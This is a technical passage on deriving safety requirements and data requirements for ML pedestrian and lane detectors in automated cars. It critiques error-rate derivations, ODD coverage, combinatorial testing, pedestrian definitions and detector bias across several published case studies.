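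A simple alternative is to assume that the model is wrong in a share e of all frames, and that each wrong frame is followed by another wrong one with probability c. The chance that all 143 frames of a given window are wrong is then e·c¹⁴². With an error rate of 2.7%, c can be at most 0.883, so errors can last at most 8.6 frames on average. Quadrupling the error rate to 11.1% lowers these limits only slightly, to 0.875 and 8 frames. But if errors last 20 frames on average (a fifth of a second), the permitted error rate drops below one in a million.

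Accuracy is therefore the wrong quantity to limit in this case. A limit on the length of error runs in video would follow much more directly from the perception requirement. SMIRK sets a target of this kind, although five images is a short sequence.

The calculation also mixes units by applying the vehicle requirement's hourly failure limit to a single window of 143 frames. An hour contains about 2,500 such windows even if they do not overlap, so the limit for each window should be roughly 2 × 10⁻¹³.

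#### Why 0.973 became 0.889

Shahbeigi and colleagues relax the 0.973 to 0.889, citing "architectural mitigations and offline validation results" but showing no calculation. This raises the permitted error rate from 2.7% to 11.1%. At 11.1%, the formula that produced the 0.027 gives a value of about 10⁷⁸, which is impossible for a probability because it exceeds 1.

A relaxation could be justified, for example, because the tracker can bridge short gaps and the detector therefore need not be right in every frame. But the 0.94-second limit in the perception requirements already allows for those gaps, and engineers could easily count that allowance twice. Validation results are a worse reason, because they show what a model can do, and using them to help set the threshold would base part of the requirement on the model being evaluated.

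The accuracy target of 0.889 has no effect, because a model that meets the other two targets, a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995, has an accuracy of at least 0.906 whatever the mix of frames. But those two targets do not guarantee the original 0.973. They permit errors in up to 9.4% of cases, about three and a half times the 2.7% they were derived from.

The recall and precision targets come from two limits. Missed markings and false detections together may occur in at most 2.7% of cases, and at most 79.8% of frames may have no detection. The second limit is the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which assumes that frames are independent, whereas the first assumes that errors persist. If both limits used the growth model with its factors capped at 1, the second would fall to 24%. Frames without a detection include those where the road has no markings and the model correctly detects none. A limit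 on these frames restricts where the car may drive and should be part of the ODD.

The two limits do not imply the published thresholds. A model that detects markings correctly in 20.2% of cases, misses them in 2.7%, and makes no false detections satisfies both limits with a recall of only 0.882. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they explored valid combinations, so they may have imposed further conditions.

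The last target limits the mean squared position error of correctly detected markings to below 0.66 m, but a mean squared error is measured in square metres. If 0.66 m² is meant, the typical error could reach 0.81 metres, which is more than the perception requirement allows. A typical error of 0.66 metres would correspond to 0.44 m². Even that target would limit only the average error, while the perception requirement concerns large errors that last.

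So the model targets do not follow from 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. The case study is still more useful than a threshold taken from elsewhere, because it gives the reason for each step and enough intermediate figures for a reviewer to find the gaps.

### Counting the errors that can cause a crash

Average accuracy also doesn't reflect where errors occur. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 50 of whom are in the car's path. One detector misses 50 people on the pavement, and another misses the 50 in the path. Both have a recall of 95%. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite earlier work showing that high recall doesn't directly imply safe operation, nor low recall unsafe operation, because the consequences of an error depend on the situation. In their example, missing a speed-limit sign is less dangerous on an empty highway than on a busy one.

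Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, build this into the derivation. They point out that safety cases for whole vehicles speak of crashes, while those for ML components speak of correctly classified images, and that the argument connecting the two is usually absent. Their template supplies it by splitting the probability of a crash caused by perception errors into three factors for each hazard:

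P(crash) ≤ P(crash | scenario and error pattern) × P(error pattern | scenario) × P(scenario).

The scenario is a driving situation in which a wrong action by the car would cause a crash. The error pattern is the sequence of perception errors that would lead the car to take that action. Engineers find the pattern by analysing the brakes, the tracker and the planning software, so only the middle factor depends on the model. They then split that factor by conditions that make errors more likely, such as rain or a crowded scene.

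In the worked case, a car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car, and a neural network detects objects in lidar data at ten frames per second. Physics and simulation show that the most dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The tracker loses an object only after nine consecutive misses, so the detector has to miss the stopped car at least 14 times. The longest approach takes 55 frames. If misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more is

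P(14 or more misses) = Σ C(55, l) · pˡ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ, summed from l = 14 to 55.

Salay and colleagues call this a linking expression because it connects the error rate in single frames to the dangerous sequence. They measured p on frames showing a car directly ahead, taken from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, and did not count misses of any other object.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
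|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total but contribute 89% of the computed risk, even though the detector did slightly better in them than elsewhere. Their risk is high because 67 crowded frames leave so much uncertainty about the true miss rate. The team can therefore use the calculation to identify which data to collect next, which they could not have done with an overall accuracy figure.

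For a detector that finds 95% of the cars that matter, the combined probability is about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Salay and colleagues assume an intersection every 500 metres with a stopped car at each, which at 40 km/h means 80 approaches per hour. Their bound then amounts to one crash in about 125 hours of driving, although they do not make this conversion. Their figures are deliberately pessimistic, since they treat every sequence with 14 misses as a crash, even though two separate groups of nine misses would do no harm because the tracker recovers. Even so, the bound is nearly a million times higher than 10⁻⁸ per hour.

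Engineers can also run the calculation in reverse to obtain a target. If they permit the dangerous pattern in one approach per million, the linking expression allows a miss rate of about 5.4% per frame. This seemingly easy target is valid only if misses are independent from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues concede that this assumption fails for unusual cars, which the detector will probably keep missing after the first frame. If the detector never recognises one car in 1,000, the probability of the pattern is at least 1 in 1,000 per approach, ten times their total for everything else. The same problem occurred with a pedestrian when SMIRK's anomaly detector repeatedly rejected the construction worker.

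One proposal is to use separate linking expressions for typical and atypical cars. For pedestrians, this would mean one target for the miss rate per frame and another for the share of people whom the detector misses during the whole approach. The second target is more demanding, and testers have to verify it by counting people, because counting frames would hide the people who are never detected.

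Later work has adopted parts of this approach. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the template to a camera-based detector with the same 9 + 5 misses, and treats a miss as hazardous only if it occurs inside a defined region of interest. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) also defines a zone around the vehicle, but uses it for a requirement during operation that a majority of independent perception models confirm each object in the zone before the car's software uses it. This limits false alarms better than misses, because the requirement is still satisfied if no model detects a person and there is therefore no object to confirm.

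*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines the quality of a detection, its relevance to a possible collision, and the time it takes into a single score that developers can use to compare perception systems. This score is better than plain accuracy for choosing between two detectors. Its drawback as a safety target is that nobody can say which crash rate a given score corresponds to, whereas Salay and colleagues' metric is part of a calculation of the crash rate.

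These calculations all rest on assumptions about how errors behave on the road, and engineers can check those assumptions after release. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes a recommendation to attach measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case, so that engineers notice when an assumption stops holding. For a pedestrian detector, a good indicator would be how many times in a row it misses a pedestrian, provided that another sensor can reveal the misses.

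### Human vision as a yardstick

Engineers can also set a target without a crash calculation by comparing the model with people. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) requires that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it must not affect the model's. This gives a limit for conditions such as frost or blur, for which no braking formula exists.

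They first need a measure of how much an image has changed. Adding the same amount of brightness can help in a dark image and ruin a bright one, so they do not use the settings of the image filter. They use VIF, an existing measure of perceived image quality that equals 1 when the changed image is as good as the original, and define the visual change as

Δᵥ = 1 − VIF,

or zero if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image. They then determined from experiments with about 2,000 participants how large Δᵥ can become before people recognise cars less reliably.

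To select the changes, Hu and colleagues kept 954 of the 1,470 entries in a published checklist of computer vision hazards. They compared these with 50 image transformations from two software collections and arrived at eight, including frost, defocus blur, brightness and contrast. They set two requirements for each. Correctness preservation means the model is at least as accurate on the changed images as on the originals. Prediction preservation means it gives the same answer before and after the change, right or wrong, so testers can check it without labels. For frost, the limits are Δᵥ ≤ 0.84 and Δᵥ ≤ 0.91.

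Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers and found reliability gaps that existing methods had not detected. Many of those methods cover only changes that people can barely see, even though real frost is easy to see.

These requirements are relative, which seriously limits their use as targets for a pedestrian detector. A model that finds 60% of pedestrians in clear images and 60% in frosty ones satisfies correctness preservation. The detector therefore needs a separate target for clear conditions, which has to come from the hazard. The limits for frost come from people recognising cars in still photographs, and may be quite different for a pedestrian 20 pixels tall.

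Human performance is also too low a standard in some conditions. People overlook pedestrians in the dark, so a car can meet a human-level requirement and still hit them. Human vision therefore works best as a minimum. If drivers can still see a person through a certain amount of frost, the model should be able to as well.

### The missing vehicle-level breakdown

The targets discussed so far either came from earlier examples or depended on a permitted failure rate for the component. ISO/PAS 8800 does not explain how to obtain that rate. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) object in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that the specification assumes someone has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the vehicle-level risk criterion into error rates for the AI component. In their view, those standards do not make this possible for cars that drive without constant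 supervision. ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown but is vague about the method. ISO 26262 calls for developers to fix every error they find, which no perception system can satisfy. Their example is a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres to an accuracy of one metre along the road. Intensive testing will always turn up cases that violate it.

The framework comes from BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away until it signals that it needs help. Werling and colleagues do not see the same problem in systems that a driver supervises. In their lane-keeping example, a steering limiter prevents violent movements and the driver corrects gentle ones, so one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours may be acceptable. This is 100,000 times the rate that Shahbeigi and colleagues start from. Engineers therefore have to establish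 whether a driver is watching before they derive any target for a model.

Werling and colleagues start with the harm that human drivers cause. In an invented example, people driving in comparable traffic suffer 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The automated system must stay below this rate by an additional safety factor. The engineers give each hazardous scenario a share of the permitted rate, and for sudden events they calculate

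injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × P(wrong reaction) × P(collision) × P(injury),

where each probability assumes that the preceding event has occurred. Suppose a pedestrian scenario has a budget of 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour and occurs once in 100 hours. If half of all wrong reactions lead to a collision and a fifth of the collisions to a severe injury, the car may react wrongly in 1 of 100,000 encounters. This number is what the linking expression of Salay and colleagues needs as its input.

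A single detector can hardly meet such a figure, and proving that it does would take an enormous number of encounters, so the framework relies on redundant sensors. Werling and colleagues describe three sensors of different types that trigger braking when at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate the miss rates at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, which gives a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the combined system. If testers recorded only whether the whole system braked, they would need about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate. This hundredfold reduction in testing holds only if the sensors fail independently.

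The framework does more than multiply fixed error rates, partly because sensors or conditions may depend on one another. The engineers measure how each component's errors vary with factors such as weather and the movement of other road users. They then simulate these errors in a very large number of randomly varied situations and compare the resulting injury rate with the criterion. Individual violations of a component requirement are acceptable as long as the simulation accounts for them.

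The simulation assesses the car's safety better than a chain of thresholds does, but it needs measured errors, which exist only after the team has trained a detector. The team has to specify the training data before then, so the first targets have to be estimates, derived with formulas like those above and a cautious assumption about how long errors last. Once the simulation runs, a sensitivity analysis shows which uncertainties contribute most to the risk. The engineers can then tighten the detector's target or collect more data in the conditions where they know too little about its errors.

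## Defining the conditions and the pedestrians the data must cover

A target such as SMIRK's 7% miss rate is incomplete until engineers specify the conditions and people for which it must hold. AMLAS calls this specification a robustness requirement. In both worked pedestrian cases, it starts as one sentence stating that the component must perform as required in every situation the car may encounter within its ODD. Nobody can collect images of every situation, so engineers first break the ODD down into attributes, such as rain or the pedestrian's age, and give each a short list of values that an annotator could tick for an image.

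### From an ODD to a list of attributes

ISO 34503 provides the main headings: scenery, which stays in place, environmental conditions, and dynamic elements, which move. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) uses these terms for a detector that has to find drones, and gives each element its own attributes, such as the sun's position in the sky. For the crossing that Gauerhof and colleagues analyse, an extract from such a list might look like this (the values are illustrative):

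| Part of the ODD | Attribute | Values | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Side on which traffic drives | left | fixed |
| Scenery | Type of crossing | zebra, signal-controlled | variable |
| Environmental conditions | Rain | none, light, heavy | variable |
| Environmental conditions | Air temperature | below 0 °C, 0–25 °C, above 25 °C | variable, excluded as irrelevant |
| Dynamic elements | Age of pedestrian | child, adult | variable |

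The tags follow the scheme of Shahbeigi and colleagues, who mark each attribute in their lane-keeping case as fixed or variable and record whether it is relevant to the model.

The detector needs its own list of conditions in addition to the car's. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes how aircraft engineers can allocate the operational design domain (ODD) downwards along with the requirements, so that each layer of the design has its own ODD. A car's ODD may include a speed limit but not dirt on the lens. For the detector, speed matters mainly because it causes motion blur and determines how far away people must be recognisable, while dirt can hide a person completely.

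Borg and colleagues took the headings for SMIRK's operating conditions from a taxonomy by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and gave almost every attribute a single value. The road is asphalt with one lane, clear markings and a gravel shoulder, and it runs through green fields. The sun is overhead, the headlights are off and the sensors are clean. They chose ideal conditions so that they could complete a whole safety case.

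### Growing the domain one attribute at a time

A realistic ODD has too many values to handle at once. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore divide it into partial operational domains (PODs), subsets of the ODD that describe specific operating conditions. They start with a simple one, POD₀, such as a highway in sunshine, and derive the model's performance targets for it. Then they change an attribute that affects the model, such as the weather from sun to rain, to form POD₁. They merge each new POD into a tree of attributes and continue until the PODs together cover everything in the ODD that is relevant to the model. Each finished requirement consists of performance targets and the PODs in which they must hold.

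A merged tree can include every attribute value and still miss combinations of values. Suppose POD₀ is a dry day, POD₁ a rainy day and POD₂ a dry night. The tree then contains both kinds of weather and both kinds of light, but no POD contains rain at night, when headlights glare on the wet road. With ten attributes of five values each, a team that changes only one attribute of POD₀ at a time needs 41 PODs to include every value, and those 41 contain only 36% of the possible pairs of values. The method allows PODs that differ from POD₀ in several attributes, so the team can add the missing combinations, but only if it checks for combinations as well as single values.

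Machine-learning engineers, safety engineers and domain specialists decide together whether an attribute is irrelevant. They need to decide carefully because leaving one out saves a great deal of work. In the lane-keeping case, road surface quality stays in because it affects lane detection, while air temperature may not matter. An excluded attribute remains in the ODD with a tag, so that a reviewer can tell it was left out deliberately.

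The tag should also include the reason a condition is irrelevant. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper on worn and faulty cameras, lists extreme temperature among the factors that can degrade the image. Temperature also changes how pedestrians look, because people wear hoods and thick coats in freezing weather. If temperature is tagged only as "irrelevant", another team may copy the tag into a pedestrian project. Adding the reason, "lane markings look the same at any temperature", lets that team see that it does not apply to people.

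### SMIRK's grid of scenarios

Because SMIRK's road and weather never change, its developers could generate every combination of the remaining values. The simulated car stands still while one pedestrian moves in a straight line at constant speed:

| Movement | Combinations | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the left | 4 speeds × 7 angles × 10 distances | 280 |
| Crossing from the right | 4 speeds × 7 angles × 10 distances | 280 |
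| Towards the car | 4 speeds × 7 sideways offsets | 28 |
| Away from the car | 4 speeds × 7 sideways offsets | 28 |
| Total for each appearance | | 616 |

The speeds range from 1 to 4 m/s, the crossing angles from 30° to 150°, and the starting distances from 10 to 100 metres. With eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue, these ranges give 4,928 scenarios. Another 100 scenarios show spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, for which the car should not brake.

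Even a full grid has gaps if one of its axes is missing a value. SMIRK's ODD includes pedestrians who stand still, whom Borg and colleagues describe as known to be difficult for some detection systems. But the slowest speed in the grid is 1 m/s, so none of the 4,928 scenarios has a stationary person. The scenarios also lack girls and female road workers, because the catalogue has none.

Individual data sets can also have gaps that the collection as a whole does not. The developers put each figure in only one data set, which keeps the test independent. That left three adults and 1,848 scenarios for development, and the only child is in the verification data. The model therefore has to learn from three adults to recognise pedestrians of any size and appearance.

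### When a full grid is impossible

Even a modest list of ten attributes with five values each gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Recording each combination for ten seconds on real roads would take over three years of continuous driving, even with no time spent waiting for rain, children or low sun.

Combinatorial testing covers all small combinations instead. In its pairwise form, every value of an attribute occurs at least once with every value of every other attribute. For k attributes with v values each, the number of combinations of t values from different attributes is

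C(k, t) · vᵗ.

With 10 attributes (k = 10) that each take one of 5 values (v = 5), there are 1,125 possible pairs of values from different attributes (t = 2). Each image contains 45 of these pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen images can cover them all.

Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, apply this method at Bosch to a child crossing in front of a car at an intersection. They describe the scene with ten attributes, such as time of day, fog, street condition and the person's contrast with the background. The values of these attributes can be combined in 11,520 ways, or 9,216 if wet and icy streets always reflect light. A software tool covered all 321 possible pairs of values with 21 test cases. It needed 73 test cases to cover all combinations of three values and 1,224 to cover all combinations of six.

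They compared this with random selection, which they used to imitate untargeted data collection. On average, 21 random cases missed about 28 pairs and 50 missed about three, while 100 usually missed at most two. Planned selection therefore needed about a fifth as many cases. The difference would probably be larger for real driving, because a test fleet drives on far more dry streets than icy ones.

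The tool can also find gaps in existing data. Eight earlier scenarios covered 175 of the 321 pairs, and 15 more were enough to cover the rest. Adding an attribute later requires relatively few new test cases. When the team added road friction to a model of road layouts with 420 test cases, it needed at most 63 new ones. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, also at Bosch, propose using synthetic images in their method for closing data gaps, because recording dangerous situations on real roads is slow and risky.

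Gladisch and colleagues' figures for public data sets overstate their coverage. The training images of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, cover 89.8% of pairs, and the training and validation images of the larger AEV data set together cover 96.4%. However, Cityscapes lacks detailed descriptions of its images, so the team counted which types of labelled object appear together. A person and a traffic light in one image count as a covered pair even if every person in the data set is an adult in daylight. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* addresses the lack of descriptions by generating them with foundation models (large pre-trained models) and allows for their errors.

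### What pairwise coverage leaves out

A data set with full pairwise coverage can contain children at night, children in rain, and rain at night, but no child on a rainy night. Ten attributes with five values each have 15,000 three-value combinations, and 40 test cases can contain at most 4,800 of them.

The method's guarantee also depends on how engineers define the attributes, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for tests of models that answer questions about images. If light and rain are separate attributes, a child on a rainy night is a combination of three values, which pairwise testing may miss. If the team merges light and rain into one attribute with values such as "dry day" and "rainy night", the same case is a pair, so pairwise testing must include it. Engineers can therefore merge attributes that they expect to be dangerous together.

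Pairwise testing was developed for ordinary software, where case studies found that many errors result from a single value or a combination of two. A program usually repeats such an error whenever the same values occur, so one test can reveal it. A neural network, however, may detect one child on a wet evening and miss another in the same conditions. Gladisch and colleagues acknowledge that a single variation may need many images, especially for training. Pairwise coverage therefore sets a minimum for variety but does not determine how much data a team needs.

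A coverage set does not provide a representative miss rate. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) reports an experiment in which test sets with two-, three- and four-way coverage failed to reproduce the developer's quality figures. As the coverage became stricter, the test data resembled the training data less. This is expected because a coverage set contains rare conditions about as often as common ones. To calculate injuries per hour, engineers have to weight each condition by how often it occurs or collect a second sample that reflects real traffic.

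### Situation coverage for a degraded camera

Situation coverage measures how many of the relevant external situations a team has considered, whereas code coverage measures how much of the program the tests have run. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues use it to write robustness requirements for cameras. They start with a published list of factors that degrade the image, such as a scratched lens or a loose mounting, and give each one states such as "normal", "low" and "high". Then they combine the states within five groups:

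- differences in manufacturing: 72 situations
- changes over time: 36
- wear and damage in use: 108
- environment: 12
- interaction with the rest of the car: 24

Each situation becomes a POD. For example, the crossing requirement is then that the component must identify pedestrians from 50 metres under all conditions in that POD.

The five grids contain only 252 situations because they are separate; combining them would produce about 80 million. For example, glare that saturates the sensor is in the environment group and a scratched lens is in the use group, so no row combines them, although a scratch is probably most harmful when the sun shines on it. Shahbeigi and colleagues have not yet tested the framework in experiments, and they leave the choice of which situations to prioritise to future work. Pairwise selection across the groups would be one practical option.

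They also remove combinations that they consider infeasible, which reduces the grid from 144 rows to 108, the number that remains if a vehicle impact always moves the camera. Their table also links scratches with obstructions on the lens, yet one row has a scratch and no obstruction. That row should stay, because a clean lens can be scratched. Engineers should delete only combinations that cannot occur, so they should keep cases where one fault occurs without another that often accompanies it.

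The framework also excludes faults that only slow the camera or make it drop frames, because they do not alter the content of an image. This exclusion is harder to justify for pedestrian detection, because a dropped frame is as harmful as a missed detection if a target limits how many frames in a row may miss a person.

### Who counts as a pedestrian

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a dictionary definition of a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which excludes wheelchair users. It suggests replacing "pedestrian" with "person" to express the intent better. However, "person" also includes the drivers of other cars.

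Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (*A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian*, 2021) tried to derive a partial definition of "pedestrian" from how people use the word. They collected 3,273 terms from a corpus of digitised books, online dictionaries and similar sources, leaving 1,207 after removing duplicates. They ranked these by how similar their use was to that of "pedestrian" in Wikipedia and Google News, kept about the top quarter, and arranged the results into a network of topics. "Wheelchair" appeared in the network but was missing from most of the commonly used data sets. Adding images of wheelchair users to the training data made the detector more accurate.

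This method can reveal something engineers have overlooked, but it depends on what people write about. The book search ended in 2000, before electric scooters became common, and the similarity filter may remove unusual pedestrians because people rarely mention them. Engineers still have to check the result against the people who use the road.

For braking, it is more useful to define the pedestrian class by the hazard, as any person outside a motor vehicle whom the car could hit. Posture, age and equipment are then attributes of that class. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) recommends a similar specification, which lists pose, movement and activity, along with things that make people harder to recognise, such as clothing, occlusion and poor light.

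Under this definition, a person lying in the road has to be included. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, not people who are sitting or lying. Engineers can exclude snow from the ODD because the car can be kept from driving in it, but they cannot keep the car from encountering somebody who has fallen. SMIRK's radar cannot trigger braking on its own, and at 50 metres a person lying down, 40 cm high, would be only about seven pixels tall in the camera image. If the detector cannot meet the requirement to detect people lying in the road, the engineers must assign that requirement to another component, such as one that brakes for any solid obstacle.

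Annotators need an explicit rule for labelling people with bicycles. Barzamini and colleagues ask whether a person is a pedestrian while riding, carrying or standing on a bicycle. If annotators answer differently, the training data will contain contradictory labels. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Confusing "pedestrian" with "cyclist" does little harm in emergency braking, since both should trigger a response, but it matters when predicting movement because a cyclist is usually faster.

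The Bosch example's attributes include adults and children, and its poses are pedestrian, jogger and cyclist. A data set could cover every combination in that model and still contain no wheelchair users, people lying down or people pushing bicycles.

### Groups that detectors miss more often

Even when a group is in the data, a detector may find its members less reliably. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images from four sets of street scenes. Two people independently labelled gender and age, while the skin-tone labels came with one of the data sets. On average, the miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The difference was 1.19 points between men and women, and 0.44 points between people with lighter and darker skin. At night, however, the detectors missed women considerably more often than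 men.

These figures may not hold for newer detectors. The evidence on age was also much stronger than the evidence on skin tone. Li and colleagues had 20,115 age labels but only 3,513 skin-tone labels, which all came from US images because the European sets contained too few people with dark skin. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier work that found a higher miss rate for darker skin. The small average gap is therefore no reason to remove skin tone from the list of attributes.

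Li and colleagues also included only people at least 50 pixels tall and barely occluded. With SMIRK's camera, a 1.10-metre child appears that tall only when within about 20 metres of the camera. The study therefore doesn't show how large the gap would be for people who appear smaller, whom a car needs to recognise earlier.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy*, a more recent test of eight detectors, examines how people's posture affects detection. It compares miss rates by leg and elbow position, the direction the body faces, and which joints are hidden, then checks whether differences remain between people of similar height in the image. This check is also important for age, because a detector that misses children only because they are small needs more small figures in its data. If it misses children more often than adults of the same size in the image, it needs more children.

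A detector can meet an average target despite such a gap. If 5% of the pedestrians in a test are children and the rest are adults, a detector that misses 6% of adults and 26% of children, a gap of 20 percentage points, still meets SMIRK's overall limit of 7%. Engineers therefore need to include each group they consider important in the data and set a separate limit for it. SMIRK's requirements don't set separate limits.

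### Conditions that nobody listed

Engineers will still overlook some conditions. Shahbeigi and colleagues expect them to discover new attributes as they add PODs, and to revise the tree and the requirements accordingly. A group of errors that the listed attributes don't explain may point to a missing one. If a detector misses many people on dry, bright days, engineers should check those images for something they have in common, such as the shadow of a fence.

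While the car is in use, software can check whether the car is still inside its ODD and, if not, trigger a fail-safe or manual mode. This works best for conditions the car can measure without the pedestrian detector. For example, it can get the type of road from a map and measure rainfall with a rain sensor.

These measurements have errors, so the data should extend slightly beyond the ODD. If the limit is 5 mm of rain per hour and the sensor may be wrong by 1 mm, the detector will sometimes have to work in 6 mm. SMIRK's training data exclude conditions outside the ODD. This is reasonable in a simulator, where the developers control the weather exactly. On a real road, the same exclusion would leave the detector untrained for conditions just past the limit.

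The software cannot check a limit for a condition that nobody listed. An anomaly detector like SMIRK's can help because it does not need a list, but the benefit depends on how the car responds. SMIRK does not brake for an unfamiliar object. Its rule is "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so it rejects the object in every later frame, even if it starts to look like a person. A self-driving car would usually be safer if it slowed down gently and checked the object with its other sensors, provided this did not happen too often. The anomaly detector also cannot help if the image looks familiar but the pedestrian detector misses someone, for example because their coat matches the wall behind them. The car then needs another sensor that can detect the person.

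## Writing and tracing the data requirements

Engineers now have a list of the road conditions and kinds of pedestrian that the detector must handle. Before collecting or labelling any images, they have to turn this list into statements about the images and labels that a second person can check. AMLAS places this work in its third stage, data management.

### The AMLAS data stage

The stage starts from the performance and robustness requirements on the model. Hawkins and colleagues divide it into four activities. Engineers write the data requirements, generate the data sets, check the data against the requirements, and assemble the results into an argument for the safety case. They also write a justification report explaining why data that meet the requirements would make an adequate model possible. Because many different data sets can meet the same requirements, they record their decisions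 during collection, labelling and augmentation in a data generation log.

The data requirements have to address four properties, which come from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a 2019 survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson:

- Relevant data match the domain in which the car will drive. An aerial photograph of a crossing is irrelevant to a camera behind a windscreen.
- Complete data cover the variation in that domain. A requirement might list sunlight, cloud, headlights on a rural road, and urban street lighting.
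- Accurate data have correct labels and measurements.
- Balanced data have a suitable distribution over classes and features. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, whose training data came overwhelmingly (93.6%) from men although doctors would use it for both sexes.

Completeness and balance are easy to confuse. Borg and colleagues describe completeness as an external perspective, which compares the data with the world, and balance as an internal one, which compares parts of the data with each other.

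Label accuracy can matter as much as the choice of images. In a study of retinal scans that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model made 30% fewer errors when the same three specialists settled the image labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

To check completeness, engineers divide each kind of variation into steps and look for combinations with no data. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a detector for 43 types of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion (the share of the sign that is hidden). This gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Engineers might find, for example, that no image shows a half-hidden 40 mph sign early in the morning in light rain. They may leave a gap if they record why it does not endanger the result.

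All three data sets must satisfy the data requirements. The verification data should also include difficult combinations of conditions that are rare in ordinary driving, such as a car driving with its high beam on along a foggy, icy road while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side.

### Fourteen requirements for the crossing

For the car that must stop at a pedestrian crossing, Gauerhof and colleagues derive fourteen data requirements, RQ4 to RQ17, from the component requirements, the ODD and the camera:

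| Parent | Data requirements | Property |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD and the car's camera | RQ4: images show a road from a vehicle's viewpoint. RQ5: crossings are of types found in the UK. RQ6: pedestrians are of types that may use them. RQ7 and RQ8: image format and camera position match the car's. | Relevant |
| RQ2 (works throughout the ODD) | RQ9, RQ10 and RQ12: a sufficient range of environmental factors, pedestrians and levels of occlusion | Complete |
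| RQ1 (identifies pedestrians at 50 m) | RQ11: a sufficient range of distances, up to the one needed for the decision to stop | Complete |
| RQ3 (copes with defined failures) | RQ13: a sufficient range of examples showing the effects of those failures | Complete |
| RQ1.2 (position within 50 cm) | RQ14: each box contains the whole pedestrian. RQ15: no box is more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that does. | Accurate |
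| RQ1.1 (misses at most 1 frame in 5) | RQ16: every pedestrian has a correct label | Accurate |
| The ODD | RQ17: comparable numbers of samples for each relevant class and feature | Balanced |

RQ7 and RQ8 guard against a change of camera between training and use. Lenses can differ in how they bend straight lines, darken the corners of the picture and add coloured fringes to edges, so a model trained on images from one lens may do worse on images from another.

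The completeness requirements address another weakness. A learned model can come to rely on any feature that hardly varies in the data. If every pedestrian in the images wears a long coat, the network may learn to detect coats. For RQ13, engineers take each failure listed in a failure analysis of the car and obtain images that show its effects.

RQ5 and RQ6 only restrict what the data may contain, so a data set showing only healthy adults at zebra crossings satisfies both. But when Gauerhof and colleagues audited a public data set, they failed it on RQ6 partly because it lacked people with disabilities and people carrying umbrellas. They applied RQ6 as if it required every type of pedestrian, which is what RQ10 requires. A requirement should state whether it excludes something or demands it, because otherwise two reviewers could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same images.

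#### From 50 centimetres to the edges of a box

RQ14 and RQ15 have the most explicit derivation of the set. Testers measure the detector's position error against the labelled box. If the annotator left an arm outside the box, the detector could agree with the label and still be more than 50 cm from the pedestrian's true edge. RQ14 therefore requires the box to contain the whole person. Annotators could satisfy that rule with enormous boxes, which would mark free road as occupied, so RQ15 limits the box's size.

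The 10% in RQ15 does not come from the 50 cm limit, however, and is stricter than that limit requires for distant pedestrians. With SMIRK's camera, a person half a metre wide is about nine pixels wide at 50 metres. Ten per cent of that is less than one pixel, so an annotator who draws the box one pixel too wide breaks the rule. That pixel corresponds to only 5.5 cm on the road, about a ninth of the permitted error. A tolerance of "ten per cent or one pixel, whichever is larger" would serve the 50 cm limit just as well, and annotators could follow it.

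The rule can allow far too much error in distance along the road. If the box were 10% too tall, a system that estimates distance from box height would place a pedestrian at 45.5 metres instead of 50. Gauerhof and colleagues avoid this problem because their stereo camera can measure distance by comparing two views. The link from RQ1.2 to RQ15 therefore depends on the choice of sensor, and engineers should record that assumption next to the link.

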